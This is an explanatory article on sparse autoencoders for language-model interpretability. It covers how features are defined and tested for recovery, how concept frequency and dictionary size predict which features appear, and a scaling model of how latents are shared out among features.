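# Predicting which features a sparse autoencoder will recover before training it

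## What a sparse autoencoder does and what counts as recovering a feature

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model. It represents each snapshot of that activity with a few active units out of thousands or millions, then rebuilds the snapshot from those units. Many units have a meaning people can recognise. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) reported in *Scaling Monosemanticity* that, in SAEs for Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet, one unit fires on references to the Golden Gate Bridge and another on bugs in computer code.

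Training is expensive, and the units come without labels. *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) describes training one SAE with 16 million units on GPT-4, using 40 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). Anyone planning such a run would want to know beforehand how well the SAE will rebuild the activity and which meaningful units it will contain. These are separate questions, and answering the second requires a definition of what counts as finding a feature.

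### Activations, features and superposition

At each layer, a language model computes a list of numbers, called the activation vector, for every token it processes. The vector can be pictured as an arrow in a space with one dimension per number. In the small model that Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) studied in *Towards Monosemanticity*, the vector had 512 numbers, one for each neuron in the layer. Individual neurons were poor units of explanation. For example, one responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

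The linear representation hypothesis holds that each property a network represents, such as "this text is in French", has its own direction in activation space instead of its own neuron. The activation vector is roughly a sum of these directions, each multiplied by the strength of its property on the current input. A *feature* is a property of the input that the network represents in its activations, usually by such a direction. A *concept* is something a person can name, such as a chemical element, before looking for its feature.

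A space of 512 dimensions has room for at most 512 mutually perpendicular directions. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) showed that small networks can represent more features than they have dimensions by letting the directions overlap, which is called superposition. The overlap causes interference, because a readout along one direction also picks up part of its neighbours. Superposition works when features are sparse, so that few are active on any one input. Interference is also smaller in high-dimensional spaces. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) placed 16,384 artificial feature directions in 768 dimensions, and the average direction had a cosine similarity of only about 0.15 with its closest neighbour, on a scale where 1 means the same direction, 0 perpendicular and −1 opposite.

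The hypothesis may not cover everything a network represents. Some features, called feature manifolds, may vary along a curve or surface instead of a single direction. Bricken and colleagues left open whether networks are really composed of features or features are a convenient description after the fact, though they took the recurrence of similar features across models as a sign that features have some independent existence.

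### The equations, with an example worked by hand

Let $x$ be an activation vector with $d$ numbers. An SAE with $n$ units computes

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{enc}(x - b_{pre}) + b_{enc}\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{dec}\,z + b_{pre}.$$

The first equation is the encoder. It takes a weighted sum of the inputs for each unit, adds a constant (the bias), and replaces negative results with zero, which is all that ReLU does. The second is the decoder, which adds up the columns of $W_{dec}$, each multiplied by the activation of its unit. A *latent* is one of the $n$ units together with its column, the decoder direction. Training adjusts the weights to minimise

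$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1 ,$$

the squared reconstruction error plus an L1 penalty, which is $\lambda$ times the sum of the latent activations. The penalty makes activity costly, so most latents stay at zero on most inputs. Gao and colleagues dropped it and used a TopK encoder, which keeps the $k$ largest latents on each input and sets the rest to zero. A third common encoder, JumpReLU, gives each latent its own learned threshold; He, Wang and colleagues (2026) used it in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, with a penalty on the number of active latents in place of their sum.

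The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) analyses an arrangement of three features, A, B and C, that lie in a plane at 120 degrees to one another. A points along (1, 0), B along (−0.5, 0.87) and C along (−0.5, −0.87). Suppose an SAE has three latents, each with one of these vectors as both its encoder weights and its decoder direction, and all biases are zero.

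| Features present | $x$ | Encoder sums (A, B, C) | Latents after ReLU | $\hat{x}$ | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A at strength 2 | (2, 0) | 2, −1, −1 | 2, 0, 0 | (2, 0) | 0 |
| A at 2 and B at 1 | (1.5, 0.87) | 1.5, 0, −1.5 | 1.5, 0, 0 | (1.5, 0) | 0.75 |
| A, B and C, each at 1 | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | (0, 0) | 0 |

When one feature is present, the ReLU removes the interference and the reconstruction is exact. When A and B are both present, A's direction cancels B's contribution to the second sum, so latent B does not activate. In the last row, the three directions cancel completely, which makes the input identical to an empty one. The SAE reconstructs it perfectly but detects none of the three features, and no other encoder could do better.

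The L1 penalty also pushes activation strengths below their true values, an effect known as shrinkage. In the example, with $\lambda = 0.1$, the loss on the first row is 0.1 × 2 = 0.2. If latent A gave 1.95 instead of 2, the squared error would rise to 0.0025 but the penalty would fall to 0.195, for a lower total of 0.1975. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, measured this shrinkage in a toy model by freezing the choice of active latents and re-optimising only their strengths. The strengths in an L1 SAE rose by 22.5 per cent on average, while those in a TopK SAE hardly changed.

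In the table, latents and features match by construction, but in a trained SAE they are not guaranteed to. Many papers, including one by Templeton and colleagues, call the latents themselves "features", which is convenient in conversation but assumes the match that one would want to test.

### Width, sparsity, splitting and absorption

The *dictionary size*, or width, is the number of latents $n$. Bricken and colleagues used up to 131,072 latents for their 512 neurons. *L0* is the average number of latents active on one input. In a TopK SAE, the designer fixes L0 by choosing $k$. With an L1 penalty, the designer chooses only $\lambda$ and measures L0 after training. In Bal's toy setting, $\lambda = 0.003$ gave an L0 of about 15 and $\lambda = 0.1$ gave an L0 of about 4.

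A latent is *dead* if it never activates on data after training, and *alive* otherwise. In practice, researchers check only a sample of data. Templeton and colleagues counted a latent as dead if it did not activate over 10 million tokens, so a working latent for something that occurs once in 100 million tokens would probably count as dead. About 2 per cent of latents were dead in their SAE with 1 million latents, 35 per cent in the one with 4 million and 65 per cent in the one with 34 million, which left some 12 million alive. A wide SAE need not have so many dead latents. Gao and colleagues saw up to 90 per cent dead latents without countermeasures, but only 7 per cent in their SAE with 16 million latents, after they changed the initial weights and added a loss term that trains dead latents.

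*Feature splitting* occurs when several narrower latents in a larger SAE replace one broad latent in a smaller SAE. A "San Francisco" latent in Templeton and colleagues' smallest SAE corresponds to two latents in the middle one and eleven in the largest. *Feature absorption* occurs when a general latent fails to fire where a more specific latent has taken over its direction. A "dog" latent might not fire on sentences about golden retrievers because the retriever latent already supplies the "dog" part of the reconstruction. Whether absorption lowers the SAE's loss depends on how features co-occur.

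### Three tests of recovery

*Recovery* means that the SAE contains a latent that matches a given feature. Researchers use three quite different criteria for a match.

Where the true direction of a feature is known, one can compare it with the decoder directions. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, score each feature $f_i$ by its best match among the decoder directions $d_j$:

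$$\mathrm{Recovery}(f_i) = \max_j \frac{\langle f_i, d_j\rangle}{\lVert f_i\rVert \, \lVert d_j\rVert}.$$

A cut-off then turns the cosine into a yes or no. Bal requires a cosine of at least 0.90. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) reports the share of features that at least one unit matches above a threshold, while Chanin and Garriga-Alonso pair latents and features one to one and average the cosines of the pairs. The share and the average are not interchangeable, because an average of 0.7 could come from uniformly mediocre matches or from a mix of perfect and very poor ones. One-to-one pairing also prevents a single latent from being credited with two features.

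The second criterion ignores directions and treats the latent as a detector. Precision is the share of its firings on which the feature is really present, and recall is the share of the feature's occurrences on which it fires. Their harmonic mean is the F1 score,

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \cdot \mathrm{precision} \cdot \mathrm{recall}}{\mathrm{precision} + \mathrm{recall}}.$$

For artificial data the label comes from the generator, but for a language model people must supply it because nobody knows the model's true features, as Chanin (2026) points out in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* Gao and colleagues used 61 yes-or-no datasets on topics such as sentiment and language, and for each they looked for the single latent that best predicted the label, using a different score from F1. They concede that the method relies on strong assumptions about which features are natural.

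The third criterion compares a concept with a written explanation of a latent. Templeton and colleagues fed Claude 3 Sonnet a prompt such as "The physicist Richard Feynman", took the five latents most active on the last token, and had the model explain what each one fires on. A human rater then judged whether an explanation singled out the concept. An explanation that mentioned mid-20th-century physicists "such as" Feynman did not count, but one that said "especially" instead barely did.

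The worked example shows that these tests can give different results. Suppose B occurs on ten inputs, alone on four and with A at twice B's strength on the other six. Latent B has the true direction, so its cosine is 1. It fires only on the four inputs where B is alone, so its precision is 1, its recall is 0.4 and its F1 score is 0.57. A rater who read those four inputs would find B every time and accept the explanation. The latent therefore passes the tests of direction and explanation but would fail any reasonably strict test of firing.

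Bal found an extreme version in trained SAEs. His toy network stored 22 features in eight dimensions, and a TopK SAE with 128 latents and $k = 4$ matched all 22 at an absolute cosine of 0.90 or better. Two of the matched latents were silent, meaning they never fired on inputs that contained their feature. In both cases the feature pointed almost exactly opposite to another one, and the SAE had learned one latent for the shared axis, which fired only on the positive side. Because Bal ignored the sign of the cosine, that latent counted as a match for both features. Neither silent match would have counted under Korznikov and colleagues' signed formula. In a deliberately worse SAE with $k = 13$, 3 of 18 matched latents were silent. These are small counts from a toy model by a single author. The 77 per cent in the paper's abstract covers every best match in an earlier run of the worse SAE, not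 just recovered features, and only one of the 17 silent latents in that run had passed the cosine threshold.

Explanation scores can also mislead. Gao and colleagues describe a unit that fires at the end of "don't stop" or "can't stop". An earlier automated method gave it a high score for an explanation that covered every "stop", although the unit would miss most occurrences of the word. A control experiment by Korznikov and colleagues is more worrying. They trained SAEs whose decoder directions had to stay close to random starting values, and the automated explanation scores were 0.87, against 0.90 for ordinary SAEs. A good explanation is therefore weak evidence that a latent has the direction of a feature. The two stricter tests, direction match and F1, do not always improve together. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso made the strength of their artificial features more variable, the direction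 match improved for every type of SAE they tried but F1 fell, apparently because strong firings make a direction easier to learn and weak ones are hard to tell from interference.

### What one knows beforehand and what one might predict

Before training an SAE, its designer can measure *concept frequency*, how often a concept occurs per token in the text corpus. The designer can also measure properties of the activations, such as their *intrinsic dimension*, the number of independent directions in which they vary locally. The designer also chooses the training setup. For example, He et al. trained SAEs on Alibaba's Qwen3 models using a corpus of educational web text, three sites within each layer, a JumpReLU encoder and, for the smallest model, widths of roughly 16,000 and 65,000 with L0 targets of 80 and 160.

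The designer does not know the network's true features or how many there are. Some latents will also die, and the designer does not know how many, so the nominal width is only an upper limit on the number of useful latents. The activations may also not determine the features. Features are *identifiable* if only one set of them fits the data, up to their order and scale. Without identifiability, two SAEs could fit the same data equally well with different dictionaries, and a forecast of which features will appear would have no single right answer.

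Within these limits, one might try to predict the reconstruction error, how many features the SAE recovers, which ones it recovers, and what kind they are.

Reconstruction error is the easiest to measure, and Gao and colleagues fitted a scaling law that predicts it from the width and $k$ alone, but it is a poor indicator of recovery. Korznikov and colleagues built activations from 3,200 known features of widely varying frequency and gave four types of SAE the correct width and the correct L0. All four explained about 71 per cent of the variance, but the TopK SAE recovered 43 per cent of the features and the other three between 7 and 9 per cent. Even an exact forecast of the error would therefore have left the number of recovered features uncertain by a factor of about five. Among the SAEs that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso compared, the type with the best reconstruction was poor at recovering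 features, and the type that recovered them best reconstructed poorly. Gao and colleagues note that an infinitely wide SAE with one active latent per input could reproduce every activation perfectly by filling the space with latents, yet would reveal no structure.

Knowing how many features an SAE recovers is not enough to identify them. Even the count is hard to get from the number of alive latents, because splitting gives several latents to one feature and other latents may match nothing. Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs when asked, but Templeton and colleagues found latents for only about 60 per cent of them in their largest SAE. Predicting which boroughs will be missing requires information about the individual concepts, and the obvious candidate is how often each one occurs in the text. An SAE can also represent a concept that has no latent of its own. For example,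 latents for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together single out New York City.

What kind of latent will appear is a separate question. A latent may be broad or narrow, and it may follow a particular word or an abstract idea. The feature behind it may be a single direction or a manifold. A forecast that San Francisco would have a latent would have been right for all three of Templeton and colleagues' SAEs, but it would have left open whether the city would have one latent or eleven. Not all the additional latents in a larger SAE come from splitting, either. Their two larger SAEs contained a group of latents about earthquakes with no nearby counterpart in the smallest one.

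## Concept frequency and dictionary size in trained autoencoders

The main evidence that frequency decides which concepts get a latent comes from Templeton and colleagues' three SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet. They looked for several hundred concepts in each SAE and compared the results with how often each concept occurs in text. The comparison gave a simple rule, but forecasting with it requires some further guesses.

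### The count in Claude 3 Sonnet

The three SAEs had about 1, 4 and 34 million latents. All used the same encoder, the same L1 penalty and activations from the same layer, halfway through the model. Templeton and colleagues chose 100 to 200 concepts from each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals, and foods (fruits and vegetables). They chose concepts that a single word expresses with little ambiguity, and included both common and rare ones.

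For each concept, they ran the search described earlier, which relies on written explanations of the most active latents. To estimate how often each concept occurs, they searched text similar to the SAEs' training data for its name with a space on either side.

Elements that appear often in the text almost always had a latent, while rare or absent ones did not. In all four categories, the larger SAEs had latents for rarer concepts. The frequency at which a concept got a latent was roughly the same in each category, so a vegetable and a city that occur equally often had similar chances of having one.

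For each SAE there is a frequency at which a concept has a 50 per cent chance of its own latent. In all three, this threshold was slightly below one divided by the number of alive latents. When Templeton and colleagues rescaled the frequencies by the number of alive latents, the three curves roughly overlapped and formed an S-shape on a logarithmic scale. They gave no equation, but a standard S-curve of this kind is

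$$P(\text{latent} \mid f) = \frac{1}{1 + (f_{50}/f)^{s}}, \qquad f_{50} \approx \frac{c}{N_{\text{alive}}},$$

where $f$ is the concept's frequency per token, $f_{50}$ is the threshold, $c$ is a number slightly below 1, and $s$ sets how steep the curve is. The rule fixes $f_{50}$ and leaves $s$ open. If $s$ were 1, a concept ten times as frequent as the threshold would have a 91 per cent chance of a latent; if $s$ were 2, the chance would be 99 per cent. So the rule locates the middle of the curve, but one cannot work out from it how many fairly common concepts an SAE will miss.

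### From the threshold to a forecast

The table applies the rule to the three runs. The last two columns give one divided by the number of latents, expressed as occurrences per 100 million tokens. The actual thresholds are slightly below the figures for alive latents.

| Width | Dead share | Alive latents | Threshold from alive latents | Threshold from full width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | 2% | 1.0 million | 97 | 95 |
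| 4,194,304 | 35% | 2.7 million | 37 | 24 |
| 33,554,432 | 65% | 12 million | 8.5 | 3.0 |

In the largest SAE, a concept needs to occur about 8 times in 100 million tokens for an even chance of having a latent. A concept that occurs 80 times would very probably have one, and a concept that occurs once probably would not.

The designer knows the width before training but has to guess what share of latents will be dead. From the smallest run to the largest, the width grew 32-fold, but the number of alive latents grew only about 11-fold. Someone who had seen only the smallest run, and assumed that 2 per cent of latents would again be dead, would have forecast a threshold of about 3 in 100 million for the largest run, which is too low by a factor of almost three. Using the middle run's 35 per cent instead would have given 4.6 in 100 million, which is still too low.

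The share of dead latents also depends on the training method. Gao and colleagues used countermeasures against dead latents and lost only 7 per cent of the 16 million in their SAE. That left about 15 million alive, more than Anthropic got from an SAE twice as wide. A forecast therefore needs the dead share from earlier runs with the same training recipe, preferably at a similar width.

Templeton and colleagues extend the rule to much rarer concepts, suggesting that one that occurs once in a billion tokens would need on the order of a billion alive latents. If 7 per cent of latents are dead, the SAE would need a width of about 1.1 billion, and if 65 per cent are dead, about 2.9 billion. Both widths are far outside the range they tested, as a billion alive latents is more than 80 times the number in their largest SAE.

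Such an SAE would also need a great deal of data. Templeton and colleagues reason that if learning a feature takes a fixed number of occurrences, the training data must grow in proportion to the number of features. The 40 billion tokens used to train the GPT-4 SAE would contain a once-in-a-billion concept only about 40 times. Gao and colleagues measured slower growth on GPT-4, where the number of tokens needed for the error to stop falling rose with the width to the power 0.65, so an SAE 100 times as wide needed about 20 times as many tokens. They point out that growth this slow cannot continue indefinitely, because each latent would end up with almost nothing to learn from. The two estimates need not conflict, because rare latents add little to the average error, which may level off before they have formed.

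The number of alive latents is uncertain because the test counts a latent as dead if it doesn't activate in 10 million tokens, which can wrongly exclude working latents for rare concepts. A concept at the threshold of Anthropic's largest SAE occurs on average 0.8 times in a sample of that size. If mentions were scattered at random, the sample would contain none about 45 per cent of the time. The figure of 12 million alive latents is therefore probably somewhat low. A latent for a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens would nearly always look dead, so checking the forecast would take a sample of several billion tokens.

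Gao and colleagues also use this cut-off during training. Latents that have been silent for 10 million tokens receive an extra training signal that pushes them towards whatever the SAE currently reconstructs badly. They say this makes one firing in 10 million tokens in some sense the minimum rate, although a weak enough signal may allow lower ones. For their 15 million alive latents, the Anthropic rule would put the threshold at about 7 in 100 million, which is below that minimum. It is an open question whether the rule holds for SAEs trained this way.

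### Zipf's law as an explanation

The threshold lies close to one over the number of alive latents, and Templeton and colleagues speculate that this is linked to Zipf's law, a regularity found in word counts and many other collections. Under Zipf's law, the $n$th most common item is about $1/n$ as frequent as the most common. If concepts follow this law, the millionth most common concept would be ten times rarer than the hundred-thousandth.

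Let the $n$th most common concept have frequency $C/n$, where $C$ is the frequency of the most common. Suppose an SAE with $N$ alive latents gives one latent to each of the $N$ most common concepts. The threshold is then the frequency of the rarest concept it covers, $C/N$. Doubling $N$ halves the threshold, and curves for different SAEs coincide when the frequencies are multiplied by $N$. For the threshold to fall slightly below $1/N$, $C$ has to be slightly below 1, which means that the most common feature is active on a large part of all tokens. This is plausible, since Gao and colleagues found a latent in GPT-2 small, an early language model from OpenAI, that is active on about 40 per cent of tokens and tracks a token's position in the text.

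The main weakness of the Zipf argument is its assumption that each concept gets one latent. The largest SAE had eleven latents for San Francisco alone. Each extra latent for a common concept leaves one fewer for rare concepts, which would raise the frequency threshold for recovery. Predicting how an SAE divides its latents between common and rare concepts requires a model of allocation, which the Zipf argument does not provide.

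Latent firing rates offer a partial check on the Zipf reading. If they followed Zipf's law, each tenfold range of firing rates would contain ten times as many latents as the range above it. Gao and colleagues instead found that the logarithm of the firing rate had a roughly bell-shaped distribution, with few latents at the rare end. This does not refute the Zipf reading, because features too rare to get a latent would be missing from the distribution. The most common firing rate also fell as the SAE got wider, which fits the idea that extra latents go to rarer features.

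Three SAEs are limited evidence that the threshold is exactly inversely proportional to the number of alive latents. If it were instead inversely proportional to that number raised to the power 0.9 or 1.1, extrapolating from the largest run would give about 1.6 billion or 0.7 billion alive latents for a once-in-a-billion concept. Provided the same relation continues that far, the forecast holds to within an order of magnitude, which is all that Templeton and colleagues claim.

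Even an autoencoder with a billion latents might not recover a very rare concept, because the model may have no separate feature for it. Readers commenting on *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a critique posted soon after the paper, made rough guesses of 67 million and 500 million total features for a model of Claude 3 Sonnet's presumed size, based on its presumed dimensions and memory. If either guess is near the truth, at least half of the billion latents would not match a separate feature in the model.

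### How far the count can be trusted

Restricting concepts to single words makes it possible to count them, but it excludes much of what makes SAEs interesting. For example, one latent in the smallest SAE fires on many kinds of programming errors, including division by zero and calls with the wrong type of argument. A string search can't measure the frequency of "error in code", so the designer can't apply the rule to a concept like that.

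The search is crude even for single words. Templeton and colleagues note that it overcounts the element lead because the word has other meanings. Searching for a name between two spaces also misses plurals, other languages, and the name before a comma or full stop. Latents can respond to a concept in many languages. For example, the Golden Gate Bridge latent fires on Chinese, Russian and Greek descriptions of the bridge. Many concepts are therefore probably more frequent than the counts suggest. If the undercount is similar for all words, the curves would still overlap and the inverse relation would still hold, but the constant $c$ would change. The threshold's close match to one over the number of alive latents may therefore be partly an accident of the counting method.

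The human verdict is another source of error because it rests on a written explanation. Korznikov and colleagues' control experiment showed that explanations can score well even when the latents have hardly moved from random directions. An explanation may also describe only a latent's strongest activations, so a latent can be counted as matching a concept and still detect it poorly. *Comments on Anthropic’s Scaling Monosemanticity* points out that, by Anthropic's own relevance scores, the Golden Gate Bridge latent typically fires on text that has nothing to do with the bridge. Its author estimated by eye that less than 10 per cent of the activations are strong enough to justify the latent's name.

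Templeton and colleagues examined only one SAE of each size, so chance also plays a part in their results. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025) compared SAEs that differed only in their random starting values and found clearly interpretable latents in some that were missing from others. This variation could explain part of the gradual rise in the S-curve. A second run at the same width might have the same threshold but recover a different set of the concepts near it.

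The SAEs' training text closely resembled the text Claude 3 Sonnet was trained on, so a concept that was rare for the SAEs was also rare for the model. This is the hardest problem to remove. If such a concept lacks a latent, the SAE may have seen too few examples, or the model may never have formed a distinct feature for it. The London boroughs give some reason to favour the first explanation. Claude 3 Sonnet can list them all and name dozens of streets in many of them, so it has information about the 40 per cent that lack latents. But this does not prove that the model has a separate direction for each borough in the middle layer. Several broader latents might identify a borough together, just as two could identify New York City, so a missing latent also does not prove that the information is missing from the reconstruction.

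Templeton and colleagues chose the length of their largest run from a scaling analysis in which the best width and the best number of training steps increase together. Their comparison therefore cannot fully separate the effect of having more latents from the effect of training on more text.

The natural next step would be to list concepts beforehand, give each a probability of being recovered, then train the SAE and score the forecast. There seems to be no published example of this, and no replication of the count on a second model, though a systematic search might find either. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* made a similar complaint in 2024, asking for "called-shot" features, which researchers name in advance and then find, and doubting that SAEs could deliver them.

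In support, the author took 22 safety-related latents that Anthropic had listed for the smallest SAE and looked for counterparts in the list for the largest. Only 7 had one. This is weak evidence against the frequency rule, which implies that a concept common enough for an SAE with 1 million latents should be more than common enough for one with 34 million. The author compared two published lists and could not search the larger SAE itself, and one commenter put the chance at 80 per cent that a search would find at least some of the missing counterparts.

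### Probes for expected features

With their 61 yes-or-no datasets, Gao and colleagues tested whether expected features become easier to find in wider SAEs. The datasets cover 21 two-word phrases such as "living room" and "magnetic field", nine European languages, the occupations of people on Wikidata, product reviews, and questions about ethics. For each dataset they fitted a separate yes-or-no classifier to every latent and kept the best:

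$$\min_{i,w,b}\; \mathbb{E}\big[-y\log\sigma(wz_i+b) - (1-y)\log(1-\sigma(wz_i+b))\big].$$

Here $z_i$ is the value of latent $i$ before the TopK step, $y$ is the correct label (0 or 1), $w$ and $b$ are the classifier's weight and offset, and $\sigma$ turns the result into a probability. The quantity is low when a single latent predicts the label well. Gao and colleagues averaged it over all 61 tasks.

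On GPT-2 small, wider SAEs generally did better. Raising the number of active latents $k$ helped at first and then hurt. On GPT-4, the scores improved during training, but in the SAE with 16 million latents the improvement began only after about 10 billion tokens. This limits the frequency rule, because an SAE can be wide enough for a feature and still lack it if training stopped too early.

The trend with width is tentative because Gao and colleagues call the measure quite noisy. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) ran a similar test on SAEs with roughly 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 latents, and the scores were too close to separate the widths clearly. Most of the features in these tests are also common, such as whether text is in French. By the Anthropic rule, even a modestly sized SAE should already contain them, so rare concepts would provide a better test of the rule.

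A good probe score also doesn't guarantee that the SAE has recovered the concept. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) examined the best single latent for each of many probing tasks in an SAE with 131,000 latents. Some of these latents were only indirectly related to their task. For example, the best latent for identifying whether a historical figure was male fired on references to women. Others had no apparent connection with their task. A wider SAE has more latents, so it is more likely to contain one that happens to correlate with the labels.

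### The share of interpretable latents

One can also start from the latents and measure what share of them have a recognisable meaning. If that share fell steeply with width, the number of alive latents would be a poor guide to the number of concepts an SAE contains.

The broadest comparison comes from Karvonen and colleagues, who trained more than 200 SAEs of seven types. They scored each latent by having a language model write a description from example texts, then use it to predict which new texts activate the latent. Average accuracy generally rose for every type as the number of latents grew from 4,000 to 65,000. All the SAEs were trained on the same amount of text, so extra data cannot explain the rise. But absorption got worse with width, and for most types it became harder to remove a concept by switching off a fixed number of latents, as concepts became more scattered among them.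 The exception was the Matryoshka SAE, which learns broad and narrow latents together. It had only slightly more absorption at larger widths and generally improved on the removal test.

*CE-Bench* (2025) also found higher interpretability scores in wider SAEs. Its 15 SAEs had the same three widths and were trained on the same layer of the same small Google model, Gemma-2-2B, as those Karvonen and colleagues studied, so the result adds little evidence that the trend is general.

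Other results are less favourable. In *The Birth of Knowledge* (2025), which studied very small SAEs, the average explanation score peaked at 512 latents. Gao and colleagues scored explanations for 400 random latents per SAE on GPT-2 small and found it hard to see any trend with width. When they used a simpler method, which describes each latent by patterns of words, latents in wider SAEs were generally easier to explain. In medical image analysis, *Med-SegLens* (2026) compared SAEs with 8, 16 and 32 times as many latents as input dimensions and reported that 16 times was best. The smallest SAE had overly broad latents, and the largest had many dead latents and split its features too finely.

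These studies mostly report average scores, and converting them into a share of interpretable latents requires a threshold. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), on a model of protein structure, shows how much the share depends on that threshold. Its test is to find the one example that does not activate a latent among four that do, so guessing succeeds 20 per cent of the time. Of 141 latents, 61 did significantly better than chance. The paper nonetheless counts a latent as interpretable only at an accuracy of 50 per cent or more, on the grounds that the weaker criterion is too lenient.

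The same paper found that almost none of the latents that fire very often were clearly interpretable. This suggests another reason scores might rise with width, since wider SAEs have rarer latents on average. If rare latents are easier to describe, the average score would rise even if latents with the same firing rate were no better than in narrower SAEs. Ruling this out would require comparing latents with equal firing rates across widths.

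*Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (He et al., 2026) measures how well SAEs reconstruct the activations of Qwen3 models and shows that one latent can steer a model towards refusing requests. He and colleagues do not report what share of the latents is interpretable at either dictionary width, and they leave automated labelling to future work, so the "millions" in the title refers to latents that nobody has yet checked for meaning.

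Even with a reliable figure for the share of latents that are interpretable, forecasting the number of concepts would take care. If 70 per cent of the alive latents in Anthropic's largest SAE were interpretable, they would make up only about 25 per cent of its full width. A count of interpretable latents would also include San Francisco eleven times, once for each of its latents.

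## A model of how latents are shared out among features

Under the Zipf argument, every concept gets exactly one latent. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, drop that assumption. They ask how an SAE would divide a fixed number of latents among features to minimize its loss. The answer depends on how quickly frequency falls from common features to rare ones, and on how much the loss falls when a feature gets more latents. Depending on these two rates, the number of features found grows either in proportion to the number of latents or more slowly.

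The mathematics comes from Brill's *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024), which uses it to explain why neural networks' error falls steadily as they grow. In Brill's version, a network divides its capacity among separate clusters of data.

### The loss as a sum over features

Suppose feature $i$ is present on a share $p_i$ of tokens and the SAE gives it $n_i$ latents. Let $L_i(n_i)$ be the average loss, meaning squared error plus sparsity penalty, each time the feature occurs. The SAE then has to minimise

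$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_i p_i\, L_i(n_i) \qquad \text{subject to} \qquad \sum_i n_i = N.$$

Splitting the loss this way requires strong assumptions. Each latent must fire for only one feature, and its decoder direction must lie in that feature's subspace. The subspaces of different features must be perpendicular, so that their squared errors add up, by Pythagoras' theorem. The model also assumes that training finds the best division of latents among features. Since $N$ counts only latents that are used, its closest equivalent in a real autoencoder is the number of alive latents.

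In the simplest case, every feature is either absent or present at strength 1. Each occurrence of a feature adds 1 to the loss if the feature has no latent, and only the penalty $\lambda$ if it has one (ignoring shrinkage). A second latent for the same feature doesn't reduce the loss further. Suppose three features occur on 10, 4 and 1 per cent of tokens, $\lambda$ is 0.1, and there are two latents. Covering the two most common features gives an average loss per token of 0.01 + 0.004 + 0.01 = 0.024, while covering the first and third gives 0.051. In general, covering feature $i$, which occurs on a fraction $p_i$ of tokens, reduces the loss by $p_i(1-\lambda)$, so $N$ latents go to the $N$ most frequent features, one each. Minimising the loss therefore produces the division assumed in the Zipf argument.

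To find out how the loss changes with width, Michaud and colleagues assume that the $i$th most common feature has a frequency proportional to $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$. Zipf's law is the case $\alpha = 0$, and a larger $\alpha$ means that frequencies fall faster. The loss that could still be removed comes from the features beyond the $N$th, whose total frequency is proportional to $N^{-\alpha}$.

### Why an SAE might give one feature many latents

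For a feature manifold, such as temperature or the day of the week, a second or tenth latent can still lower the loss.

Extra latents can lower an SAE's loss on a manifold it already reconstructs perfectly, because they reduce the L1 penalty. For example, four latents pointing right, up, left and down can reconstruct every point on a circle of radius 1 exactly. But a point at 45 degrees needs two of them at strength 0.71 each, so the L1 penalty applies to a total of 1.41. A latent aimed straight at the point would need a strength of only 1. With eight evenly spaced latents, the largest total for any point on the circle is 1.08. Covering a manifold with many narrow latents in this way is called tiling. When Michaud and colleagues trained SAEs on a circle, the loss kept falling slightly until dozens of latents covered the circle.

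They therefore replace the all-or-nothing loss with one that declines gradually, $L(n) = n^{-\beta}$, where a small $\beta$ means that each extra latent helps only a little but the gains continue for a long time. One more latent for feature $i$ now lowers the total loss by about $\beta p_i n_i^{-(1+\beta)}$. In the best division this gain is the same for every feature, since otherwise moving a latent from one feature to another would lower the loss. It follows that

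$$n_i \propto p_i^{1/(1+\beta)} \propto i^{-\gamma}, \qquad \gamma = \frac{1+\alpha}{1+\beta}.$$

Let $D$ be the number of features that get at least one latent. The rarest of them has about one, so $n_i \approx (D/i)^{\gamma}$, and adding these up gives

$$N \approx D^{\gamma} \sum_{i=1}^{D} i^{-\gamma}.$$

If $\alpha$ is below $\beta$, then $\gamma$ is below 1 and the sum grows roughly as $D^{1-\gamma}/(1-\gamma)$. This makes $N$ proportional to $D$, so doubling the number of latents doubles the number of features found. The ratio need not be one to one, though. With $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 1$, for example, the equations give about one feature for every four latents.

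If $\beta$ is below $\alpha$, then $\gamma$ is above 1 and the sum levels off at a constant. $N$ is now proportional to $D^{\gamma}$, which means that

$$D(N) \propto N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}.$$

The exponent is below 1, so the share of latents that recover a new feature shrinks towards zero as the SAE gets wider. With $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.05$, the exponent is 1.05/1.5 = 0.7. An SAE a hundred times as wide would recover only $100^{0.7}$, or about 25, times as many features. Its reconstruction loss would still fall as $N^{-\beta}$, but mostly because the SAE tiles common manifolds more finely.

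In Brill's setting, theory fixes both exponents. A model of randomly connected clusters gives $\alpha = 1$, and the counterpart of $\beta$ for a network of ReLU units is also 1. These values lie exactly on the boundary between the two regimes. Nobody has a comparable derivation for SAEs, so both exponents have to be measured.

### A single manifold can be enough

Real features presumably do not all share one loss curve. Michaud and colleagues therefore ran a simulation in which the most frequent feature is a manifold whose loss falls gradually as it gets more latents, and every other feature needs only one latent. They set $\alpha$ to 0.5. When $\beta$ was far below that, an SAE with 100 million latents recovered only 3 million features, and the manifold took up the remaining latents.

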